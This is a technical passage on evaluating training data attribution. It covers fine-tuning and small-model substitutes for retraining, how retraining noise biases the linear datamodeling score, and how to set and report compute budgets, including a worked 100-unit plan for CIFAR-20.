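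Jiao and colleagues come closer to replacing pretraining. In one of their benchmark tasks, an attribution method selects text from a large web corpus. Instead of pretraining a model on the selection, they take a partly trained model and train it for 200 steps on 100,000 examples, with a schedule designed to imitate the end of pretraining. They repeat this from an early and a late checkpoint, because the most useful data can change during training. They cite earlier work in which results from such short runs carried over to full training.

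Fine-tuning a checkpoint substitutes for a full training run, but it measures what new text adds to a model already trained on other text. This helps a developer decide which data to use next, but it cannot show what a source the checkpoint was already trained on contributed.

### A single gradient step and full retraining

The cheapest possible fine-tuning run has one step. The tail-patch score uses such a run to check an attribution method. The analyst takes the $k$ training passages that the method ranks highest for a generated sentence $x$, makes one gradient step on them and measures how the probability of the sentence changes. The version that Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use is

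$$\tau_k=\frac{|\pi_{\theta^*}(x)-\pi_{\theta_k}(x)|}{\pi_{\theta^*}(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the sentence's probability under the finished model and $\pi_{\theta_k}(x)$ its probability after the step. The score ignores whether the probability rises or falls.

DABGO attributes a generated sentence to training passages by taking ten gradient steps on each of two copies of the model, making one copy more likely to produce the sentence and the other less likely. It then ranks the passages by how much their loss differs between the copies. The method was tested on two small models trained from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For 25 generated Wikipedia sentences, DABGO's top ten passages ($k=10$) changed the probability of the sentence by 77.7% on average, compared with 57.0% for a keyword search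 and 8.8% for random passages. On the Gutenberg model, even ten random passages changed it by 50%.

The tail-patch score may favour DABGO for a simple mathematical reason. With a small learning rate $\eta$, one step on a training passage $z$ changes the loss on the sentence $x$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

Swapping $x$ and $z$ gives the same number. DABGO trains on the sentence and measures the effect on the passages, and the tail-patch test does the reverse. They also differ because DABGO rescales its gradients and takes more steps. Still, a method could do well on the tail-patch test by predicting how the finished model responds to further training, without identifying the passages that mattered in the original training.

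Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained the Gutenberg model from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest, at most 0.6% of its training data. Removing DABGO's top passages consistently raised the loss on the generated sentence more than removing those of three other methods. The check covered only four generated sentences. Testing these with four methods and three removal sizes would take 48 retrained models, which explains the small sample.

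The experiment supports the claim that DABGO finds influential passages. It is weak evidence that the tail-patch score can replace retraining, because it compares only a few methods and does not show whether the two measures agree for individual sets of passages. The experiment with pictures of clothing is another reason to be cautious about rankings from a single step.

### Training a smaller model from scratch

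An analyst can also use the available compute to train a smaller model from scratch on each subset. This model has no traces of the removed data because it was never trained on them. The substitution error comes instead from the difference in size, since data that help a large model may do little for a small one.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, measured this difference for language models. They chose ten training datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four picked by selection methods. They trained a reference model of 760 million parameters and several smaller models, down to 40 million, on each dataset. They then used six test sets to check whether the datasets that gave the large model a low loss did the same for the small models.

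The losses of the models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of the large reference model, although training them took 175 times less compute. With 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, the correlation remained high on four of the test sets but was poor on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. The savings are this large because the researchers scaled the amount of text with model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. For comparison, sparsified fine-tuning was 5.3 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-20. Training a 57-million-parameter model on each of 500 subsets would take less compute than training the large model three times.

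A small model can be a useful proxy for a large one even if it performs badly. On two tests, the small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with the large model's across datasets.

However, ten very different datasets are easier to tell apart than two subsets that share half their contributors. Khaddaj and colleagues also tested a harder task, selecting individual pieces of training text for the 760-million-parameter model. Selections based on smaller models always beat random ones, but their advantage began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. A model large enough to compare whole sources may therefore be too small to compare individual examples.

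The direct attribution test covered only image classifiers. It used TRAK scores calculated on small networks to predict how the largest network would behave after retraining on subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the LDS fell only from 21% to 19%, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. This shows that a gradient method can use a smaller model, but it does not test retraining the small model on every subset.

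In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic about small models trained with ordinary settings. They compared 23 ways of assembling training data for language models, using small models of 70 and 125 million parameters and target models of up to 1 billion. They tuned the target models' training settings separately for each dataset, as developers do. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

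At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models was below 0.75. When the small models' learning rate dropped below $10^{-4}$, the correlation rose above 0.92. In one case, a slight change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If $\ell$ is the training loss, $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on test data and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_{\text{val}}$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the test loss by about

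$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell$$

In a made-up example, training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss by $-3\eta+2\eta^2$ on one dataset and by $-2\eta+0.5\eta^2$ on another. The first dataset lowers the loss more at $\eta=0.1$ (0.28 against 0.195), but the second lowers it more at $\eta=1$ (1.5 against 1). A very small learning rate makes the second term negligible, so the ranking depends mostly on how well the training gradient matches the test data. Wang and colleagues recommend learning rates of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ for the small models, and prove for a simplified type of network that small rates preserve the ranking if the network is wide enough.

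This remedy suits properties based on loss. It is less promising for a property measured on generated samples, because a model trained at such a low rate may be too undertrained to produce samples worth rating. The finding also raises a question about retraining. Lin and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-20 model for 20,000 steps on every subset, whether it had 500 images or 9,500, so some of the differences in the property may reflect how well those settings suited each subset.

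Other researchers have tried much smaller models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 datasets, to predict how the datasets will rank when used to train models with 1 billion parameters. The smallest models have 4 million parameters and need about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the 1-billion-parameter models need. The measure of success is decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that rank in the same order for small and large models. Wang and colleagues object that DataDecide used the same training settings for every dataset, so its large models may not show which dataset is best when the settings are tuned for each one.

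All these comparisons replace training a large model on each dataset, but the datasets are whole corpora and the aim is to choose the best one. None of the language-model experiments uses small models to estimate contributors' Shapley values and then tests those values on large models.

*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) avoids training a model on each subset. It trains one copy of a language model on each part of the data, then estimates the effect of any combination of parts by averaging the parameters of the corresponding copies and evaluating the resulting model. With 20 contributors, this would take 20 training runs. Each of the roughly one million subsets would then need only an average and an evaluation. The substitution error is the difference between the averaged model and one trained on the combined data.

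### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same text

No published study seems to have compared both LoRA and full fine-tuning with training a language model from scratch on the same data subsets. The nearest experiments compare the two kinds of fine-tuning only with each other.

*Donors and Recipients* (2025) examines how training on one task or language affects performance on others. In a small check, the performance changes from LoRA and full fine-tuning had a correlation of about 0.83. Their average difference was only 0.04 percentage points, but the changes had the same sign in only about 67% of cases. Some of the mismatches may involve changes too small to matter. Still, attribution requires accurate individual effects, which a near-zero average difference does not ensure.

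*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems that need the same reasoning approach as the test with training on problems about the same topic. The advantage of the first kind of data, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 12.2 | 10.4 |
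| Gemma-3-4B | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Average | 11.1 | 12.0 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning favour the same kind of data on four models, but the size of the advantage differs by 1.8 to 4.5 points. On a fifth model, full fine-tuning failed to converge and showed an advantage of only 0.5 points, compared with 9.1 for LoRA. The full fine-tuning results come from a single random seed, so some of these differences may be noise.

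The missing comparison would take little compute on a small model. Berdoz and colleagues could retrain their Gutenberg model repeatedly because it had only 2 million tokens of training data. A researcher could train such a model from scratch on each of 50 subsets of authors, then take the model trained on all the authors and fine-tune it separately on each of the same subsets, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning.

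## How to set and report a compute budget

A comparison of attribution methods needs two compute budgets, one for computing the scores and one for testing them on newly retrained models. The testing budget is often larger. Lin and colleagues tested their scores on 100 held-out subsets at each of three sizes, which makes 300 retrained models. They also mention three independent sets of these subsets, which would make 900, but in their table captions they describe the three repeats as random initialisations. Testing on CIFAR-20 therefore took 300 to 900 retraining units, while computing scores from 500 subsets with sparsified fine-tuning took 94. They reduced CIFAR-100 to 20 classes to make the testing feasible.

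### How retraining noise lowers the LDS

Suppose we retrain a model on subset $S$ with random seed $\xi$. The measured property is $F(S)+\varepsilon(S,\xi)$, where $F(S)$ is the average over all seeds and $\varepsilon$ is retraining noise. An attribution method can at best predict $F(S)$, so noise lowers the LDS even when the method predicts $F(S)$ perfectly.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Averaging $R$ seeds for each subset divides the variance of the noise by $R$. The noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the property unchanged but increases the variance of the property. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, this gives

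$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\text{variance of the noise}}{\text{variance of }F(S)\text{ across subsets}}$$

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for an image classifier and two language models. The last four columns apply the formula to show what fraction of the true correlation remains:

| Model | λ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
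|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3.43 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT on question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With one seed per subset, perfect scores for the classifier would reach a correlation of only 0.47.

None of these values carries over to a diffusion model. The classifier started from random weights and the language models from pretrained ones. In all three cases the attributed quantity was the output on a single test example, which should be noisier than a score computed over 10,240 generated images.

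If the properties follow a bell curve, the differences that Lu and colleagues measured between two retraining runs imply a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.04 for CIFAR-20, 0.09 for ArtBench and 0.2 for Fashion-Product. But their subsets ranged from very few contributors to nearly all of them, while the subsets in an LDS test all have the same size. If subset size explained nine-tenths of the variance of $F(S)$ on CIFAR-20, $\lambda$ at a fixed size would be ten times as large, or about 0.4. An analyst therefore has to estimate $\lambda$ again for each model, property and subset size.

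If all methods are tested on the same retrained models, noise doesn't favour any of them, because under the formula it shrinks every correlation by the same factor. It does distort comparisons between datasets. A large $\lambda$ may help explain the low scores on CelebA-HQ, because the same amount of noise lowers the correlations more when the models differ little in diversity.

### More seeds or more subsets

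With a fixed number of retraining runs, using more seeds per subset leaves fewer subsets. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, $\lambda$ is 3.43 and the budget is 100 runs. For a correlation $r$ measured over $M$ subsets, the error from the choice of subsets is roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt M$.

| Seeds per subset | Subsets | Expected correlation | Chance error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
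| 2 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Five seeds are best here. Vary and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for $N$ runs, and the number of seeds that minimises this bound grows as $\lambda^{2/3}N^{1/3}$. With that number of seeds, the bound falls as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many runs.

The best choice is different if the aim is to find out which of two methods is better. Noise shrinks the gap between their correlations by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, and having only $N/R$ subsets makes the chance error proportional to $\sqrt{R/N}$. The size of the gap relative to the chance error is therefore proportional to

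$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{R+\lambda}}$$

This is largest at $R=1$ for any $\lambda$, so a researcher who only wants to rank methods should retrain once on each subset and use as many subsets as possible.

### Correcting the LDS with two seeds

The true correlation can also be estimated without averaging over many seeds, because two runs per subset are enough to measure the noise and subtract it. Vary and colleagues do this as follows, shown here with invented numbers:

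1. Retrain on every subset with two independent seeds and measure the property each time.
2. For each subset, take half the squared difference between the two measurements. The average over all subsets estimates the variance of the noise, say 1.2.
3. Average the two measurements for each subset and calculate the variance of these averages across subsets, say 1.6. Half the noise variance, 0.6, is still in this figure.
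4. Subtract it. The variance of $F(S)$ is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, which makes $\lambda$ equal to 1.2.
5. Take the covariance between the averages and the summed attribution scores, say 0.5, and divide it by the standard deviations of $F(S)$ and of the summed scores. If both are 1, the corrected correlation is 0.5. Without the correction it would be $0.5/\sqrt{1.6}$, or 0.40.

The LDS is a rank correlation, so the result has to be converted from a Pearson correlation $r$ to Spearman's correlation. For bivariate normal data, Spearman's correlation is $\frac6\pi\arcsin(r/2)$, which turns 0.5 into 0.48. Across 220 combinations of dataset, attribution method and number of runs, the average discrepancy from the bivariate normal prediction stayed below 0.006.

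With this correction, the error falls as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of eight. The same noise estimate can be used to reproduce the LDS that a test with five seeds would have given, for comparison with older papers. This took between a fifth and half as many retrained models as running all five seeds for the same accuracy.

Those savings come from tests that averaged the LDS over 481 to 2,000 test examples. A property of the whole model gives only one LDS, so averaging can't reduce the random error that comes from estimating the noise. In the 100-run example above, the two-seed correction has an error of about 0.23 by a standard approximation, no better than averaging five seeds. With 400 runs, the error is about 0.11, compared with 0.14 for the best uncorrected choice. On a small budget, the correction removes the downward bias but may not make the estimate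 more accurate.

### Correcting for a small number of subsets

Spearman's correlation has another bias when the number of subsets $M$ is small. On average it comes out slightly too close to zero. Vary and colleagues remove this with a formula from 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the Spearman correlation and $\hat\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which is the share of subset pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

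On the CIFAR-10 classifier, 32 subsets with the correction gave the same accuracy as 96 without it, and just four subsets gave an error of 3.2%. But each subset required 40 retrained models, so four subsets required 160. The result was also an average over 2,000 test images, which removes most of the chance error and leaves mainly the bias.

With a single property, chance error is the main problem. For a true LDS of 0.6 with 100 subsets, the expected bias is about −0.005, while the chance error is 0.06 or more. The formula takes no extra compute, but an analyst cannot expect it to cut the number of retrained models by two-thirds.

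### What the LDS leaves out

Even a noise-free LDS tests only how well the sum of individual scores predicts a subset's property. Quirke and colleagues state a similar assumption for the methods in their library, that the effect of removing a group of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails completely. Restated with flowers and lorries, two contributors supply flowers and two supply lorries. The property is 1 if the model can draw both subjects and 0 otherwise. Every contributor has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the prediction for any pair is their sum, 1/2. But the property is 1 for the four pairs that contain both subjects and 0 for the other two. Because the predictions are all equal, they cannot be ranked, and the LDS is undefined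 even though the Shapley values are exactly right.

Reducing a model of group interactions to one score per group can make its predictions much less accurate. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to chain arithmetic steps, using eight groups of training data that partly duplicated and partly complemented each other. They then fitted models to predict performance from which groups were in the training subset. A kernel regression, which can represent interactions between groups, made predictions for new four-group subsets that had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the retrained results. When they replaced its predictions with sums of one Shapley value per group, the correlation fell to 0.39. A linear model's correlation was 0.34 with or without this reduction. They designed the task to have strong interactions, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere.

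Researchers who fit a model with interactions, such as boosted trees, should report both the LDS of the scores and how well the model itself predicts results for new subsets. If the scores determine payments, their distance from the true Shapley values matters more than either measure.

With few contributors, one can measure how far estimated Shapley values are from the exact ones. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a text classifier with LoRA on all 256 subsets of eight data groups, which gave them exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP with 128 subsets had a median error of 12%, while Shapley values taken from five kinds of fitted model had errors of 33% to 37%.

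A similar test could isolate the substitution error on CIFAR-20. Merging the 20 classes into five bundles of four would leave only 30 subsets besides the empty and full sets. Retraining on all of them would take 30 units, and sparsified fine-tuning would take about 6. The difference between the two sets of Shapley values would contain no subset-sampling error, although some retraining noise would remain.

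### What to count in the attribution budget

The cost of attribution has a part that grows with the number of subsets and a part that does not. If the budget is $B$, the one-off cost $K$ and the cost per subset $c$, the number of subsets is

$$M=\frac{B-K}{c}$$

The compute for each subset must include training, generating the samples and measuring the property. The one-off compute should include at least pruning, restoring the pruned model's quality, and searching for a good learning rate and number of fine-tuning steps. Lin and colleagues report training and generation times for each subset, but their runtime table has no entry for these one-off steps.

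Searching for a learning rate and step count can easily take longer than the pruning. Trying three of each on ten CIFAR-20 subsets takes 90 runs of sparsified fine-tuning, or about 17 units. Saving a model partway through each run avoids training separately for the shorter step counts, but each saved model still has to generate its own images, which takes about three-quarters as long as a full run.

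If the researcher retrains models to choose these settings, the compute used to train them also counts toward the substitute's budget. The final scores should be tested against other retrained models, because settings chosen to match particular models will look better on those models than on new ones. Retraining needs no such search, since the settings of the original training run are already known.

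A fixed one-off cost matters most when the budget is small. Sparsified fine-tuning costs 0.187 units per subset on CIFAR-20. With an assumed one-off cost of 10 units, the number of affordable subsets changes as follows:

| Budget (retraining units) | Subsets without the one-off cost | Subsets with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 107 | 53 | 50% |
| 100 | 535 | 481 | 10% |
| 500 | 2,674 | 2,620 | 2% |

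At a budget of 20 units, leaving out the one-off compute doubles the apparent number of subsets. Substitutes also have their greatest advantage over retraining at such budgets, so the omission could change the result of a comparison.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) shows how large this effect can be when selecting training data. Yin and Rush trained more than 600 language models on data chosen by different methods, including LESS, which compares gradients to find examples that resemble the target task. Preparing LESS took 54 hours, and choosing the data then took less than a minute. By Yin and Rush's operation counts, selection with LESS took about 1.8 times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the entire dataset of about 100 million tokens.

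A one-off step takes less compute per use when several uses share it. In an analysis by Yin and Rush, LESS became competitive when 10 target tasks shared the preparation, and came out ahead with 20. Similarly, an analyst who attributes several properties of one image generator can use the same fine-tuned models, and often the same images, for all of them. The analyst should then report how many properties shared the compute budget.

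A comparison can leave out compute that every method shares if the report lists it. Examples include training the original model and preparing the CelebA-HQ data, for which Lin and colleagues converted all the training images to compressed form once and saved the results.

### Elapsed time, GPU-hours and operation counts

The ranking of the methods can depend on how the researcher measures compute. Consider 100 subsets of CIFAR-20 on 100 GPUs, and assume that restoring the pruned model takes as much training as the original model:

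| Measure | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Sparsified fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (minutes) | 98 | 25 | 95 |
| GPU-hours | 164 | 42 | 32 |
| Operations (million forward passes) | 486 | 121 | 72 |

Plain fine-tuning finishes first because the analyst can start every run at once. With sparsified fine-tuning, 99 GPUs sit idle for 77 minutes while one restores the pruned model, so the whole job takes almost as long as retraining. Sparsified fine-tuning still uses the fewest GPU-hours, 23% fewer than plain fine-tuning. It uses about 40% fewer operations, but the saving in GPU-hours is smaller because the GPUs run the pruned network less efficiently.

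Elapsed time is useful to someone with a deadline, but it means little unless the report also gives the number of GPUs.

GPU-hours are the measure closest to what the analyst pays for, but they are comparable only on the same type of GPU. They also include delays unrelated to the method, such as slow data loading, which may have inflated the CelebA-HQ timings for plain fine-tuning.

Operation counts don't depend on the hardware, but they can show savings that make no noticeable difference in practice, such as those from pruning single weights. They can also omit work done on other processors. For example, Yin and Rush count almost zero operations for selecting data by matching words because it runs on a CPU.

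A sensible practice is to set the budget in GPU-hours on one named type of GPU and convert it to retraining units for the model being studied. Reporting operation counts too would let readers spot timings that are not due to the method.

### Equal subsets and equal compute

Methods can be compared at the same number of subsets, to measure how much information each run provides, or at the same compute, to decide which method an analyst should use. The two comparisons can favor different methods. On CIFAR-20, retraining was better when each method used 500 subsets, but sparsified fine-tuning was better when each used about 100 units of compute.

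Yin and Rush found the same reversal in data selection. When every method selected the same amount of training data, LESS was consistently the best. When they also counted the compute used for selection, simple word matching and small embedding models did better than LESS for 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. LESS became worthwhile only for a 70-billion-parameter model, because training it took far more compute than selecting the data with a 7-billion-parameter model.

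One experiment can compare methods both at equal compute and at equal numbers of subsets. The researcher draws a single ordered list of subsets and runs every method on them in order until that method's compute budget runs out. Methods that use less compute per subset get further down the list. The final scores give the comparison at equal compute, and scores computed only from the subsets that all methods completed give the other.

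### A plan for 100 retraining units

Suppose an analyst has 100 retraining units both to attribute the Inception Score of the CIFAR-20 model to its 20 contributors and to check the result. The compute per subset comes from the published running times. The compute for pruning is an assumption, and the split of the budget is a judgement.

| Step | Runs | Units | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: retrain on 6 subsets, 2 seeds each | 12 | 12.0 | Two seeds: evidence. Six subsets: judgement |
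| Prune the model and restore its quality | 1 | 0.8 | Assumed cost |
| Pilot: sparsified fine-tuning, same 6 subsets, 2 seeds | 12 | 2.2 | Judgement |
| Pilot: plain fine-tuning, same 6 subsets, 2 seeds | 12 | 3.1 | Judgement |
| Attribution: 150 subsets and their complements | 300 | 56.1 | Complements: evidence from feature attribution. Number: judgement |
| Scoring: retrain on 24 new subsets, 1 seed each | 24 | 24.0 | One seed: follows from the noise formula. Number: judgement |
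| Reserve for failed runs | – | 1.8 | Judgement |

Attribution gets more than half the budget because sparsified fine-tuning did badly on CIFAR-20 with only 100 subsets. The budget is too small for a broad search, so the plan uses Lin and colleagues' published setting of 1,000 steps.

The pilot should cover very different subset sizes, because traces of removed data probably matter most when many contributors are missing. Three subsets of 1, 5 and 10 classes, together with their complements, would do this. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

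| Classes in subset | Retrained, two seeds | Substitute, two seeds | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0, 4.2 | 3.7, 3.7 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 5.1, 4.9 | 4.4, 4.6 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 6.0, 6.2 | 5.9, 5.7 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 6.3, 6.1 | 5.4, 5.6 | −0.7 |
| 15 | 7.0, 7.2 | 6.7, 6.7 | −0.4 |
| 19 | 7.3, 7.3 | 6.7, 6.9 | −0.5 |

The substitute's score is 0.47 too low on average. This constant shift is harmless if the analyst also measures the full-data property $v(D)$ on the restored pruned model and samples every subset with its complement. Variation in the difference between the substitute's score and the retrained score can still change the ranking, and this difference has a variance of 0.019. Seed noise, estimated as half the mean squared difference between seeds, has a variance of 0.017 for retraining and 0.013 for the substitute. Averaging two seeds halves both, so noise accounts for 0.015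 of the 0.019. The remaining 0.004 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06 that depends on the subset.

Six subsets are too few to measure such a small error accurately. They are enough to detect a substitute that fails badly and to show whether plain fine-tuning is much worse than sparsified fine-tuning on the same subsets, but not to determine the budget at which retraining would outperform the substitute. If both substitutes did badly, the 56 units for attribution would go toward retraining on 56 subsets instead.

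After the 300 attribution runs, the analyst can check without more training how much of the remaining error comes from sampling subsets. Vary and colleagues predict the LDS of a large ensemble of attribution runs from a small one, using the same formula as for retraining noise. In their tests of gradient methods, the predictions usually used only two runs and were within 0.008 of the measured LDS. The method should also work for KernelSHAP if the two runs are separate halves of the sample, but this is untested.

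The analyst would compute one set of scores from the first 75 subsets and their complements and another from the second 75. If the correlation between the two sets is $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio of each half is $(1-q)/q$. With unlimited subsets, the LDS from all 300 runs would rise by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1-q}{2q}}$$

For $q=0.6$, this is 1.15, so an LDS of 0.50 could rise to 0.58 at most. Adding more subsets would therefore help only a little. The rest of the shortfall would have to come from substitution error, interactions between contributors or noise in the retrained test models.

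The 24 scoring subsets should all contain ten classes, because dividing them among three sizes would leave only eight of each size. The noise estimate from the pilot can be used to correct the LDS. Suppose the measured Inception Scores of the 24 models have a variance of 0.050. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.017 leaves 0.033, so $\lambda$ is about 0.5 and a measured LDS of 0.50 becomes 0.61. But a noise estimate from six pairs can easily be off by more than half, so the corrected LDS could be anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.73. The analyst should report the uncorrected LDS first and give the corrected one as a range.

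The report should also show how the LDS changes with the budget. Recomputing the scores from the first 100, 200 and 300 subsets on the list takes no further training. These points lie at about 37, 56 and 74 units, including the pilot and the pruning. Starting the curve at 19 units would leave out the compute used to choose and prepare the substitute.

Each point needs an interval that reflects the random choice of both the attribution subsets and the test subsets. One way to compute it is to resample the 150 complementary pairs with replacement, refit the regression, resample the 24 test subsets and recompute the LDS, repeating the whole procedure about a thousand times.

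This plan will give wide intervals. For a measured LDS of 0.50, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.75 from the 24 test subsets alone. That would be enough to show that the scores predict something, but probably not to show which of two good methods is better. With 100 test subsets, the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.63, but retraining on them would use the entire budget.
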